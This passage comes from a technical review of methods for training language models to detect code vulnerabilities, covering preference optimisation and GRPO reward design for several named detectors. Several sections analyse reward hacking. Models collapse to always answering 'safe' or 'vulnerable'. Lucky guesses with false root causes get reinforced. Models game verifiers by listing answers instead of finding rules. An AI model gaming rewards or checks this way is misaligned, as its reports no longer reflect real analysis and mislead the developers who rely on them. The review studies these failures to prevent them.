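Nie and colleagues checked the verdict and the CWE but not the root cause, which lets some bad analyses through. Li and colleagues found that about 14% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's answers with the right CWE gave the wrong cause. If the same rate applied here, roughly one in seven of the kept traces about vulnerable code would teach the student a false explanation.

The rate is probably higher for difficult flaws, because sampling many times gives luck more chances. Suppose that neither teacher understands a particular flaw, but that each attempt has a 5% chance of naming the right CWE for the wrong reason. Over 16 attempts, the chance of getting at least one such trace is

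$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

The filter would not distinguish a correct guess from a sound analysis. Keeping the shortest correct trace could make this worse if guesses tend to be shorter than careful arguments. Safe code has no CWE to identify, so any trace that ends in "not vulnerable" will pass.

VulnLLM-R often reports race conditions in harmless code, apparently because it learned too simple a rule. In one example, a function checks that a file exists and then opens it, and the model reported that an attacker could swap the file in between. Nie and colleagues explain that the file is probably in a protected system directory, where ordinary users can't swap it. They reasonably blame missing context, but the model's output also presented the danger as a fact, based on little more than a check followed by a use.

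Li and colleagues' filter is stricter because their judge compares root causes, so the right CWE isn't enough to pass.

### A better answer and a worse one

However good the filter is, imitation shows the student only answers to copy. Preference training also shows it answers to avoid. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which starts from a model that has already been through SFT and keeps an unchanged copy of it as a reference. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, it minimises

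$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference copy assigns. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly changes in the bracket affect the loss. Li and colleagues also average the logarithms over the tokens in each answer so that long traces don't dominate.

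At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the bracket is zero. The loss then falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, training can even make both answers less likely, as long as the worse one loses more.

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) avoids this by training the model to imitate the better answer, as SFT does, while also raising the odds of that answer relative to the odds of the worse one. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. ORPO doesn't need a reference copy.

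Neither formula specifies what makes one answer better than another. The model learns whatever separates the two sets of answers, so the choice of pairs matters at least as much as the choice of formula. Nie and colleagues, for example, tried DPO with short correct traces as the better answers and long ones as the worse. This hardly shortened the reasoning, and the resulting model had an F1 of 60.7% on Java, compared with 87.0% for the model trained on summaries.

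### Wrong explanations from flipped labels

In *R2Vul*, Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) needed thousands of wrong explanations that sounded convincing. They had a teacher model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, explain each function twice, first with the true label and then with the label reversed. The reversed label forced the teacher to argue that a vulnerable function was safe or that a safe one was vulnerable. They then used ORPO to train the student model to prefer the true explanation over the false one.

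The method requires few resources and produces fluent mistakes, but the two answers in every pair have opposite verdicts. For the Intel driver, the worse answer would be an argument that the driver is safe, never the overflow trace, which reaches the right verdict for a false reason. A student can therefore learn to prefer every better answer by getting the verdict right, without learning anything about what makes a root cause correct.

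R2Vul is also a clear case of rationalisation. For vulnerable functions, the prompt gives the teacher the CWEs, the CVE number and the CVE description, and instructs it to relate its explanation to them. One training trace, for a Python function that writes private data to a log, describes the flaw as one that "specifically relates to CVE-2023-1786" and lists the affected software versions. The student receives only the function, so it could produce such details only from memory or by making them up.

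Weyssow and colleagues give an example of where this can lead, from an earlier detector called MSIVD. When they gave it a Java function that creates a directory from an unchecked name, MSIVD described a crash in `vrrp_print_json`, a function from an unrelated network program.

Weyssow and colleagues took their data from fixes in C, C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. GPT-4o rated how directly each changed function was responsible for its vulnerability, from 0 to 4, and only those rated 4 stayed in the dataset as vulnerable examples. Three researchers checked 100 of these labels and confirmed 93 by majority vote. The safe examples were mostly unrelated functions, as in TrapEval's V2N, to keep the model from overfitting to vulnerable–patched pairs.

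The table gives F1 scores for student models with 1.5 billion parameters. The classifier outputs a label with no explanation, and the SFT model learned only from the true explanations.

| Language | Classifier | SFT | R2Vul |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73.9% | 70.8% | 76.8% |
| C# | 73.9% | 85.1% | 88.9% |
| Java | 79.0% | 79.2% | 85.5% |
| JavaScript | 61.5% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| Python | 72.6% | 72.7% | 79.4% |

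Adding the false explanations raised F1 by four to seven points over SFT in every language. Moving from plain labels to the true explanations raised F1 by about 11 points for C# and 7 for JavaScript, but made no real difference for Java or Python and lowered the score for C.

But these scores could come from recognising the type of code, because the safe functions are mostly unrelated to the vulnerable ones. In C, R2Vul's recall is about 50 points higher than its false positive rate. TrapEval's models had similar gaps on V2N without any reasoning, but those gaps nearly disappeared on patched code.

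Balanced test sets also overstate the model's performance. When the test set had ten safe Java functions for every vulnerable one, R2Vul's F1 fell from 85% to 39%, though it still beat SFT (35%) and the classifier (33%). If its recall stayed the same, only about a quarter of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

Weyssow and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two human experts compare R2Vul's explanations for 100 functions with those of MSIVD and of an untrained model that was asked to reflect on its answer. Each of the four judges preferred R2Vul's explanations at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude also scored the explanations on completeness, clarity and whether a developer could act on them. None of these criteria measures whether the stated cause matches the CVE, so a polished account of the wrong bug could score well on all three. The comparison also leaves out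 the SFT model, so it can't show what the false explanations added.

### Practising the weakest categories

*Boosting Vulnerability Detection of LLMs via Curriculum Preference Optimization* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReVD, which uses real patches where R2Vul uses flipped labels. Its teacher model uses the diff and the CVE information to write a "forward" explanation of what triggers the flaw in the old code and a "backward" explanation of how the new code prevents it. The student model first learns through SFT to explain the old code, the new code and the diff.

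Preference training then runs in rounds. Before each round, Wen and colleagues measure the student's accuracy on each type of vulnerability and favour the types it gets wrong most often. If the student gets 30% of use-after-free flaws right, for instance, each training example of that type has a 70% chance of entering the next round. Examples from earlier rounds stay in the training set. Each example is one of three tasks, from easy to hard: finding the vulnerable line, tracing how the program reaches it, or explaining the root cause.

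For vulnerable code, ReVD uses the explanation of that code as the better answer and the explanation of the patched version as the worse one. This contrast is sharper than R2Vul's because the worse answer may call the code safe on the basis of a check it doesn't contain, and the student has to detect that the check is missing. But the two answers still give different verdicts, so ReVD, like R2Vul, never contrasts a right and a wrong reason for the same verdict.

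The objective is Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO. It pulls the difference between the two answers towards a fixed target, whereas DPO would keep widening it. This should reduce overfitting when there are few examples.

Wen and colleagues tested ReVD on vulnerable–patched pairs, a much harder test than R2Vul's. The best version used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy with ReVD | Pairs right minus pairs reversed, with ReVD |
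|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 49.8% | 58.1% | 16.1 points |
| SVEN | 52.3% | 63.7% | 27.4 points |

The paper's headline accuracy gains of 12% and 23% are relative improvements over the best competing model. The absolute gains are 6.3 and 11.8 percentage points.

The last column adds no information beyond accuracy, because on balanced pairs it always equals twice the accuracy minus 100. It also equals the gap between recall and false positive rate, which allows a rough comparison with TrapEval. There, the same base model reached a 13-point gap on V2P after ordinary training on verdicts. The datasets differ, but a 16-point gap on PrimeVul seems small for such an elaborate method. The result on SVEN is more impressive.

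### Testing the methods on root causes

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the methods of R2Vul and ReVD, then tested the resulting models on their own pairs of vulnerable and patched code, using a judge that checks the root cause. They also trained the same model with SFT on traces from rejection sampling, and with ORPO and DPO. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from their results, show the share of answers that report the target flaw in the vulnerable code and the share that still report it after the fix.

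| Training of Qwen3-4B | Pairwise Pass@1 | Pairwise Pass@8 | Flaw reported before the fix | Flaw reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.45% | 22.2% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| R2Vul's method | 5.36% | 26.0% | 7.2% | 9.8% |
| ReVD's method | 4.63% | 23.3% | 7.0% | 17.2% |
| SFT, rejection sampling | 14.95% | 34.6% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| ORPO | 15.13% | 36.2% | 18.1% | 7.5% |
| DPO | 16.94% | 40.3% | 19.8% | 7.0% |

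Both published methods left the model with a lower Pairwise Pass@1 than it had before training. The last two columns show that the model trained by ReVD's method reported the target flaw more than twice as often in code where a developer had already fixed it.

A fix may make a flaw easier to name, which could explain the pattern. A new NULL test draws attention to NULL pointers, and ReVD's backward explanations describe the flaw that each fix prevents. A student model might learn to mention the old flaw whenever it sees the fix, without concluding that the flaw is gone. This is a guess, but the pattern would be hard to explain if the model had learned what makes the code vulnerable.

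Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to rationalisation, and in *VULPO* they classify both methods that way. Their direct comparison of the two ways to collect traces supports them. The re-test itself is weaker evidence, because several other things differ from the original studies:

- **Data.** R2Vul's original training used mostly unrelated functions as safe examples, in five languages. The re-test uses only C and C++ pairs.
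- **Context.** Weyssow and colleagues designed R2Vul for single functions. The re-test adds surrounding code to each one.
- **Starting model.** Qwen3-4B already writes long reasoning before it answers, while the original students did not. Training it on short, formulaic explanations could damage an ability that those students never had.
- **Scoring.** The original studies counted correct verdicts, but the re-test requires the right root cause. GPT-OSS-120B is also both the judge in the test and the filter for Li and colleagues' own training traces, so their models learned from answers that this judge had approved.

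The two methods do better on pairwise Pass@8. Given eight attempts, both retrained models solved slightly more pairs than the untrained one. Their answers had become less reliable, but this result shows that they hadn't simply lost the ability to find flaws.

The published VulnLLM-R model also did poorly, with a Pairwise Pass@1 of 5.08%. Li and colleagues suspect that its filter, which relies on CWE labels, let flawed reasoning into the training data. But they tested the published model instead of training Qwen3-4B with VulnLLM-R's recipe, so the different base model could also explain the low score. VulnLLM-R was also trained to give brief answers with a single CWE in a fixed format, which may not suit a test that requires a full list of flaws.

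The re-test shows that neither method dependably teaches a model to find root causes. The original results could still be correct, because a detector can be good at separating vulnerable functions from unrelated ones even if it is bad at explaining what a patch changed.

### Pairs from the student's own mistakes

Li and colleagues instead built their DPO pairs from the student's own analyses. After SFT, the student wrote eight analyses of each function, and the judge marked each one right or wrong by the root cause it gave. Each pair had a right and a wrong analysis of the same function, so the worse analysis could have the correct verdict but a false reason. ORPO pairs usually come from the teacher because the method was designed to combine imitation and preference training in one stage.

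DPO had the best Pairwise Pass@1 in the table, but most of the improvement came from SFT on well-chosen traces, which doubled the untrained model's score from 7.45% to 14.95%. DPO added about two points to that, and ORPO added only 0.2.

More SFT also made the preference training work better. Developers usually train a model for only one or two epochs (passes through the SFT data) before DPO, so that it doesn't settle too firmly into one way of answering. Li and colleagues tried up to five. Starting from the five-epoch model instead of the one-epoch model raised Pairwise Pass@1 by a relative 34.9% for DPO and 14.5% for ORPO. ORPO was ahead after one epoch of SFT, but DPO overtook it with more epochs.

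Part of the reason may be the number of usable pairs. A function yields a DPO pair only if, in eight attempts, the student analyzes it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being correct, 57% of functions will have at least one correct analysis, and at 15%, 73% will. A student with more SFT therefore produces more usable pairs, including some for harder flaws. ORPO depends less on a strong starting model because it also trains the student to imitate the better answer.

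## Reinforcement learning that rewards correct labels

Li and colleagues built their DPO pairs from the student's own mistakes, but only once, so the pairs went out of date as the student improved. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new answers throughout training. The easiest reward to compute compares the model's verdict, or the CWE it predicts, with the dataset's label. One group of researchers got clear gains in accuracy with this reward, but several other training runs left the model worse than before.

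### One step of GRPO

For each function in the training data, GRPO goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, usually eight to sixteen.
2. The reward function gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

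An older method, PPO, trains a separate "value model" to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains. In the full objective, each token of answer $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \rho_{\text{clipped}}\,A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clipped version keeps this ratio close to 1, which limits how much one update can change the model. GRPO averages the contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the group, and subtracts a penalty, $\beta D_{KL}$, where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

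All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a high reward reinforces every sentence of the analysis, true or false. The advantages also depend only on differences within the group, so if all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that function.

### Why "safe" pays

Suppose that an answer earns +1 for naming the right CWE in vulnerable code or for calling patched code safe, and −1 otherwise. Suppose also that the model names the right CWE in 5% of its answers about vulnerable code. This is realistic for a small model, since Qwen3-4B managed 16 out of 400 before training. The chance that a group of eight contains no success is

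$$0.95^8 \approx 66\%$$

In those groups every answer earns −1, so the model gets no signal, and its "safe" answers go unpunished.

Suppose five of the eight answers about patched code are "safe" and three are false alarms. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97, so each "safe" gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.97 ≈ +0.77 and each false alarm gets (−1 − 0.25) / 0.97 ≈ −1.29. The table also shows the case where one answer about vulnerable code names the right CWE.

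| Answer | Vulnerable code, no success | Vulnerable code, one success | Patched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right CWE | none | +2.65 | none |
| Other alarm | 0 | −0.38 | −1.29 |
| "Safe" | 0 | −0.38 | +0.77 |

If the model also answers "safe" five times out of eight on vulnerable code, those answers have a total advantage of about −1.9 in a group with one success. Only about a third of the groups contain a success, so the average over all groups is roughly −0.6. On patched code, the five "safe" answers have a total advantage of +3.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards "safe" about six times as strongly as away from it.

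The groups without a signal make this worse, but the reward favours "safe" even without them. In this example, 3 out of 8 answers about vulnerable code are alarms and 5% name the right CWE, so about 13% of the alarms are right. If a function has probability $v$ of being vulnerable, "safe" is correct with probability $1-v$ and an alarm with probability $0.13v$. An alarm is more likely to be correct only when $v$ is above 88%. A model that can barely tell vulnerable code from patched code will seldom estimate $v$ that high, so it earns more reward by always answering "safe". Once it does, all the answers in every group earn the same reward, so training has no signal to correct it.

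### Rewarding verdict, format and length

Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, applied GRPO to three small general-purpose models, Qwen 2.5 3B and two Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. Later comparisons call the method MARCO. The models had to summarise the code, check it for vulnerabilities, state whether it was secure and then give a verdict. They trained on a balanced selection from DiverseVul, writing 12 answers per function, and the reward had four parts:

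- 4 points if the verdict matched the label
- 4 points for using the required tags and steps
- a length bonus of $5\log(n+1)/\log 2001$ for $n$ tokens of reasoning
- 1 extra point if the last step added something to the verdict, or a 2-point penalty if it only repeated it

If the last step differed too much in meaning from the verdict, the answer scored zero. None of these rules tests whether the analysis is true, so an answer describing the nonexistent overflow in the Intel driver could earn full marks.

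Training failed when the reward gave equal weight to the verdict score and the combined score for everything else. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 8B learned the format but labeled all 5,904 test functions vulnerable. Simoni and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest that the task is so hard for small models that they default to one verdict.

The verdict score can't affect the advantages when all 12 answers agree, which explains why the models might stay at one verdict. It doesn't explain why they moved there, because always answering "vulnerable" earns no more than guessing on balanced data. Before training, Qwen 2.5 called most functions safe. Perhaps the length bonus pushed the models toward "vulnerable" because describing a flaw takes more words than saying there isn't one, but this is a guess.

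To fix this, they rescaled both scores within each group and changed the weights during training. Format and reasoning start with 90% of the weight. Once the model's average format score passes 3 out of 4, their formula cuts this share to below 30%, and the verdict dominates from then on. They also left out the division by the standard deviation. To avoid collapse, they chose model versions from near the peak of the reward, so the new weights may have only delayed the problem.

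The table shows accuracy before and after this training, with the same prompt. All three test sets are balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | DiverseVul | BigVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% → 67% | 55% → 64% | 53% → 57% |
| Llama 3B | 45% → 58% | 51% → 55% | 53% → 60% |
| Llama 8B | 45% → 62% | 51% → 62% | 50% → 58% |

Every score rose, including those on the two datasets not used in training. Some of the published figures conflict, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, Llama 8B's recall on BigVul is 59% for safe code and 91% for vulnerable code, which would imply an accuracy of 75%, but the reported accuracy is 62%.

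Simoni and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on verdicts alone. These versions were 49% to 53% accurate, except for Llama 8B on DiverseVul, which matched GRPO's 62%. The researchers conclude that GRPO's advantage probably comes from the reasoning it encourages, but the SFT results look suspiciously weak. In TrapEval, models trained only on verdicts separated vulnerable functions from unrelated ones far better, at the equivalent of 75% to 81% accuracy on balanced data. The datasets differ, but SFT on labels can clearly teach a model more than it did in Simoni and colleagues' experiment.

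The gains could also come from recognising the type of code, because most of DiverseVul's safe functions were never changed by a fix. The study has no test on vulnerable–patched pairs that would rule this out. GRPO beat SFT in every test on other programming languages, but the best GRPO model scored only 62% on the Java functions, where always answering "safe" would have scored 71%.

### What happened to the explanations

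Simoni and colleagues assessed the reasoning in two ways, and neither compares it with the actual flaw.

They first used text embeddings to measure how similar the vulnerability-checking step was to the official description of the function's CWE. For out-of-bounds writes, Qwen 2.5's average similarity rose from 41 to 48 on a scale where 100 means identical. Llama 8B improved by 1 to 9 points on the three most common categories, while Llama 3B improved on one and fell slightly on the other two. They conclude that GRPO makes the models reason with concepts that match the real weakness.

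The scores only weakly support that. Every function in a category has the same reference text, so a model whose explanations always mentioned buffers and bounds would score higher on out-of-bounds writes without finding any. Also comparing each explanation with the descriptions of the wrong CWEs would have shown whether the explanations were becoming more specific.

They also found that GRPO shortened the explanations behind correct verdicts, from about 600 tokens to 340 for Llama 8B on DiverseVul. They interpret this as more focused reasoning, and it may be, but a model can identify the wrong line as easily in a short explanation as in a long one.

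Li and colleagues later trained Qwen3-4B with their own reconstruction of the method and tested how well it identified root causes. It scored 11.5% on Pairwise Pass@1, compared with 7.45% for the untrained model and 14.95% for a model trained by SFT on traces from rejection sampling. Li and colleagues blame the verdict-based reward for misleading the training, but the SFT model also had much richer training data in its judge-approved traces. Training on labels may therefore have helped the model find root causes, but less than training on good explanations did.

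### Rewards that made detectors worse

After training VulnLLM-R on its teachers' traces, Nie and colleagues tried to improve it with GRPO. The reward was highest for a correct verdict with the right CWE, lower for a correct verdict alone, lower still for a wrong answer and lowest for bad formatting. The share of vulnerabilities that the model missed rose "dramatically", and they left reinforcement learning for future work.

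They suspect the model is reward hacking by answering "safe". That answer is easier because an alarm earns the full reward only if it names the right CWE, and the model gets no penalty when every answer in a group is wrong. This hypothesis doesn't quite fit their reward, because on vulnerable code an alarm with the wrong CWE still scores higher than "safe".

The pressure could instead come from the safe code, assuming that a correct "safe" answer received the top score. For example, the top three levels might be worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. On balanced data, a model that can't tell vulnerable code from safe code and rarely names the right CWE would then average 0.5 points by answering "safe" and little more than 0.25 by reporting a vulnerability.

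Their choice of training samples may also have contributed. They used only samples that the teachers had failed on, which probably include unusually many wrong labels. If many were safe functions that the teachers had flagged as vulnerable, "safe" would also have been the right answer more often than usual.

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test, starting from an SFT version of Qwen3-4B and changing only the reward. One reward gave +1 for the right CWE or a close relative in the official hierarchy, and −1 for a wrong one. Performance dropped sharply as the model learned to call nearly everything safe. Another gave +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Performance fell less with this reward, but the model still ended up worse than the SFT version. Li and colleagues report the same two failures in *VULPO*, but this isn't an independent replication because the team, model and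 data overlap.

### Paying for lucky guesses

Li and colleagues explain the two failures differently. They attribute the damage from the verdict reward to lucky guesses, which earn the same reward as sound analyses. Suppose the model writes eight answers about the unpatched Intel driver. Two find the missing NULL check, three describe the imaginary overflow, and three say "safe". The five answers that report a vulnerability each get an advantage of +0.77, so training reinforces the false explanation in three answers and the true one in only two, with equal strength each time.

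Such guesses are common. Before training, only about a ninth of Qwen3-4B's correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with the right root cause. Li and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of these guesses, so their explanation is still a hypothesis. They did get better results when they rewarded the root cause instead, which supports it.

On vulnerable–patched pairs, though, a model that reports the imaginary overflow equally often in both versions gains reward on the vulnerable one and loses it on the patched one. The rewards roughly cancel out, leaving noise. Training pushes the model consistently in one direction only if the model can use some difference between the versions, such as an extra check in the patched code. The model could then learn that shortcut and attach any explanation to it.

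*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reward outside vulnerability detection, by training two copies of a model to find the rule that determines which trains travel east. One copy was rewarded whenever its rule gave the right labels for the example trains, and it increasingly listed the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. For the other copy, the checker renamed the trains first, so a list of names no longer worked, and that copy hardly used the shortcut. Because only the checker differed, this is good evidence that rewarding correct labels can cause shortcuts.

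The size of the effect varies widely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO with a faulty checker raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. But in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), coding models trained on tests that accepted some wrong programs differed from models trained on stricter tests by only 0.2 percentage points on new problems.

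The difference may depend on how easily the model produces wrong answers that pass the check. In the faulty-checker experiment, more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong when training began, whereas the coding models' rewarded mistakes did not become more common during training. Qwen3-4B's alarms look more like the faulty-checker case, because most of the correct ones gave the wrong cause.

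Some newer detectors are still trained with a reward that depends mostly on the verdict. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives the verdict a weight of 0.6 and the evidence and the CWE a combined 0.4. A correct verdict with no valid evidence therefore scores higher than a wrong verdict with full marks for the evidence and the CWE.

### When one label is easier to earn

Li and colleagues attribute the failure of the CWE reward to unequal difficulty, because naming the right weakness is much harder than answering "safe". This explanation is also a hypothesis, but they observed the collapse itself, and it went in the direction expected from the arithmetic. The rise in missed vulnerabilities in VulnLLM-R was in the same direction. Li and colleagues later gave vulnerable samples more weight to correct for the imbalance. Adding this weighting alone improved their results modestly.

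*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies similar tasks, including judging whether programs are correct or buggy. It divides the expected reward for an honest attempt (the chance of success times the reward for it) by the reward for bluffing. In one run with a ratio of 0.93, honest verdicts fell from 79% to 19% within 20 training steps and recovered only to 38% by the end. In three runs with a ratio of 1.07, they never fell below 67%. A small change in the reward may therefore determine whether a model keeps attempting the harder answer.

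Unequal difficulty can't explain every collapse, because the models that Simoni and colleagues trained with equal weights didn't have to name a CWE and still ended up answering "vulnerable" every time.

A CWE reward can also work when there is no easy label to fall back on. Adnan, Srun and Kuhn (2026), in *From Evaluation to Optimisation*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to name the weakness in Python functions. Every function had a CWE to name, and the reward gave partial credit according to how close the answer was in the CWE hierarchy:

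$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{penalty for the predicted CWE}}{\text{maximum penalty}}$$

On a dataset not used in training, the model's total penalty fell by 27.9%, while SFT made it worse than the untrained model. Partial credit probably helped too, because some wrong answers in a group can be less wrong than others. Adnan and colleagues also credit the $D_{KL}$ penalty with keeping the model from always naming the most common weakness. Li and colleagues had set that penalty to zero, so the missing "safe" option may only partly explain why one CWE reward worked and the other failed.

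## Reinforcement learning that rewards correct analysis

A judge model can often distinguish a sound analysis from a lucky guess, which a reward based on labels can't do. In two studies, Li and colleagues therefore used a judge during training as well as testing. *From SFT to RL* compares several rewards and produces a detector called OpenVul. *VULPO*, named after its training method, gives extra weight to difficult examples. Both studies train Qwen3-4B and roughly triple its Pairwise Pass@1.

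### Rewarding the root cause

The judge receives the same reference as in testing (the CVE description, the developer's message and the diff) and applies the same rules. The reward is +1 if the judge accepts the answer and −1 otherwise.

In the previous section's hypothetical example, two of the eight answers about the unpatched Intel driver find the missing NULL check, three describe an overflow that doesn't exist, and three say "safe". A verdict reward gives all five answers that call the code vulnerable the same advantage, +0.77. The root-cause reward gives the two correct analyses +1.73 each and the other six answers −0.58 each, so training discourages the false overflow analysis as strongly as the "safe" verdict.

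Li and colleagues found that this reward worked much better than rewarding the verdict or the CWE, both of which had left the model worse than its SFT starting point. It also takes more compute, because the judge has to read every answer. With eight answers for each of about 15,600 training functions, one pass through the data requires about 125,000 judgements. Their released code assigns four GPUs to the judge, eight to training and two to generating answers.

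Because the judge does not penalize extra false alarms, a model could learn to list as many possible flaws as it can. This would increase its reward on vulnerable code, and would reduce its reward on patched code only when the list included the repaired flaw. Counting the flaws listed per answer before and after training would show whether this happened.

### A checklist for each function

The root-cause reward treats all correct analyses as equally good. To distinguish between them, Li and colleagues also tried a reward based on a checklist written for each function. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge model, writes the checklist in advance from the code, the CVE description, the developer's message and the diff. For vulnerable code it covers three things:

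- **Type** ($r_1$): +1 if the analysis reports the right type of vulnerability, −1 if it doesn't.
- **Location** ($r_2$): 1 for citing the faulty code, 0.5 for citing only the right variable or the surrounding logic, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reasoning** ($r_3$): 1 for explaining both the cause and the consequence, 0.5 for a vaguer account, and 0 for a wrong or generic one.

The total reward is

$$R = 0.4\,r_1 + 0.2\,r_2 + 0.4\,r_3$$

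Location and reasoning add points only if the model identifies the type of flaw correctly. For patched code, the three items become not reporting the old type of flaw, citing the new safeguard, and explaining why it works.

Suppose the model writes eight answers about the unpatched Intel driver, all with the verdict "vulnerable". One identifies the missing NULL check on the device's name. Two report a NULL pointer dereference but attribute it to the memory allocated just afterwards, which the driver does check. The other five describe the overflow. The table shows the reward and the resulting GRPO advantage for each answer.

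| Stated cause | Root-cause reward | Advantage | Checklist reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on the name | +1 | +2.65 | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0 | +1.99 |
| Missing check on the next allocation | −1 | −0.38 | 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 0.4 | +0.83 |
| Buffer overflow | −1 | −0.38 | −0.4 | −0.73 |

A verdict reward would give all eight answers the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them. The checklist ranks them sensibly, but it also reinforces the second explanation, which names the right type of flaw in the wrong place. The root-cause reward discourages that explanation. The checklist therefore shares some of the weakness of CWE rewards, although if the model produced more fully correct answers, the group's average would rise and the advantage of these half-right answers would shrink.

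Partial credit may help early in training, when fully correct analyses are rare. Li and colleagues report that checklists made training more efficient than the plain root-cause reward, but that designing and generating them took considerable effort. Generating a checklist takes only one extra model call per function, compared with eight judgements per function in every pass. Mistakes in a checklist could matter more, because the judge is given only the checklist and the analysis, so it cannot detect when the checklist describes the flaw wrongly.

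### How VULPO weights its rewards

The first version of *VULPO*, from 2025, had no checklists. A judge compared each answer directly with the CVE description, the developer's message and the diff, and the reward had these parts:

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Root cause agrees with the reference | +0.6, or −0.6 if it doesn't |
| Points to the code that the fix changed | 0.2, 0.1 or 0 |
| Explanation matches the CVE description or the developer's message | 0.2, 0.1 or 0 |
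| Answer breaks the required format | −0.2 |
| Reasoning and final answer reach opposite conclusions | lowest score on every part |

The last rule was needed because some models reasoned that the code was safe and then answered "vulnerable", or the reverse. The revised version of the study uses checklists similar to those above.

VULPO then multiplies the reward $r_i$ of each answer by two weights and subtracts the group's mean:

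$$r'_i = w_l\, w_s\, r_i, \qquad A_i = r'_i - \text{mean}(r')$$

The label weight $w_l$ is greater than 1 for vulnerable code, because finding a flaw is harder than not reporting one. The sample weight $w_s$ depends on $c$, the share of the group's answers that are correct. It is 3 when none are correct, 1 when half are and 0 when all are. One power function with these values is

$$w_s = 3\,(1-c)^{1.585}$$

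VULPO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues explain that the division gives easy questions too much influence, but there is a simpler reason why it has to go. All eight answers in a group concern the same function, so they share the same $w_l$ and $w_s$. Multiplying every reward in a group by $w$ also multiplies the standard deviation by $w$, and dividing would cancel both weights exactly. (The objective printed in the paper seems to apply the weights more than once, but the text describes applying them once.)

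The weights can greatly change a correct answer's advantage. Suppose one of eight answers about a vulnerable function earns full marks, the other seven earn −0.6, and $w_l$ is 2 (a made-up value). The correct answer's advantage is then about +6.8, compared with +2.65 under ordinary GRPO. If seven of eight answers about a patched function are correct, each of those seven gets only about +0.02, compared with +0.38 under ordinary GRPO.

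The label weight also creates a new temptation. Consider a model that can guess the likely flaw in a function but can't tell whether a patch has fixed it, so it reports that flaw with probability $q$ in both versions. Counting only the root-cause points, its expected reward over the pair is

$$0.6\,(w_l - 1)(2q - 1)$$

With $w_l = 1$ this is zero whatever $q$ is. With any larger weight it grows with $q$, so the model gains by reporting the flaw whether or not the code still contains it. Li and colleagues observed a similar effect when they varied the weight. A small weight left many flaws undetected, and a moderate one raised recall without hurting precision, but a very large one caused many more false positives.

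Lu and colleagues faced the same imbalance when they trained their own detector, DAGVUL. They gave positive rewards for correctly identifying where a flaw takes effect, and also checked that the reasoning was true. They report that their models did not drift towards calling everything safe.

### What each part adds

Li and colleagues removed parts of VULPO one or two at a time. The table gives results from the study's first version. Accuracy is the share of answers that report the target flaw in vulnerable code or don't report it in patched code. The last two columns, partly calculated from the published accuracy and F1, give the share of answers that report the target flaw before and after the fix.

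| Training | Accuracy | Reported before the fix | Reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.4% | 46.7% | 29.8% |
| Detailed reward, no weights | 59.4% | 51.5% | 32.7% |
| Detailed reward and sample weight | 60.7% | 50.3% | 28.9% |
| Detailed reward and label weight | 65.7% | 67.1% | 35.7% |
| Both weights, no detailed reward | 67.9% | 69.6% | 33.8% |
| Everything | 68.3% | 75.7% | 39.2% |

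The label weight made the largest difference. With it, the model reported the target flaw 16 points more often in vulnerable code but only 3 points more often in patched code, so the weight did more than lower the model's threshold for reporting a flaw. The sample weight added much less.

Without either weight, the detailed reward barely improved on SFT. Adding it to the two weights raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, because the model reported the flaw about 6 points more often in code before the fix and 5 points more often in code after it. Li and colleagues expected a small effect, since the root cause accounts for most of the reward in either case. The extra reward for location and explanation may have made the correct analyses more useful to developers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

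The size of each gain is uncertain because these results depend on a weak judge. The first version used GPT-4.1 mini both to assign the rewards and to score the tests, and this model later accepted 59 wrong analyses out of 400.

### Starting point and training data

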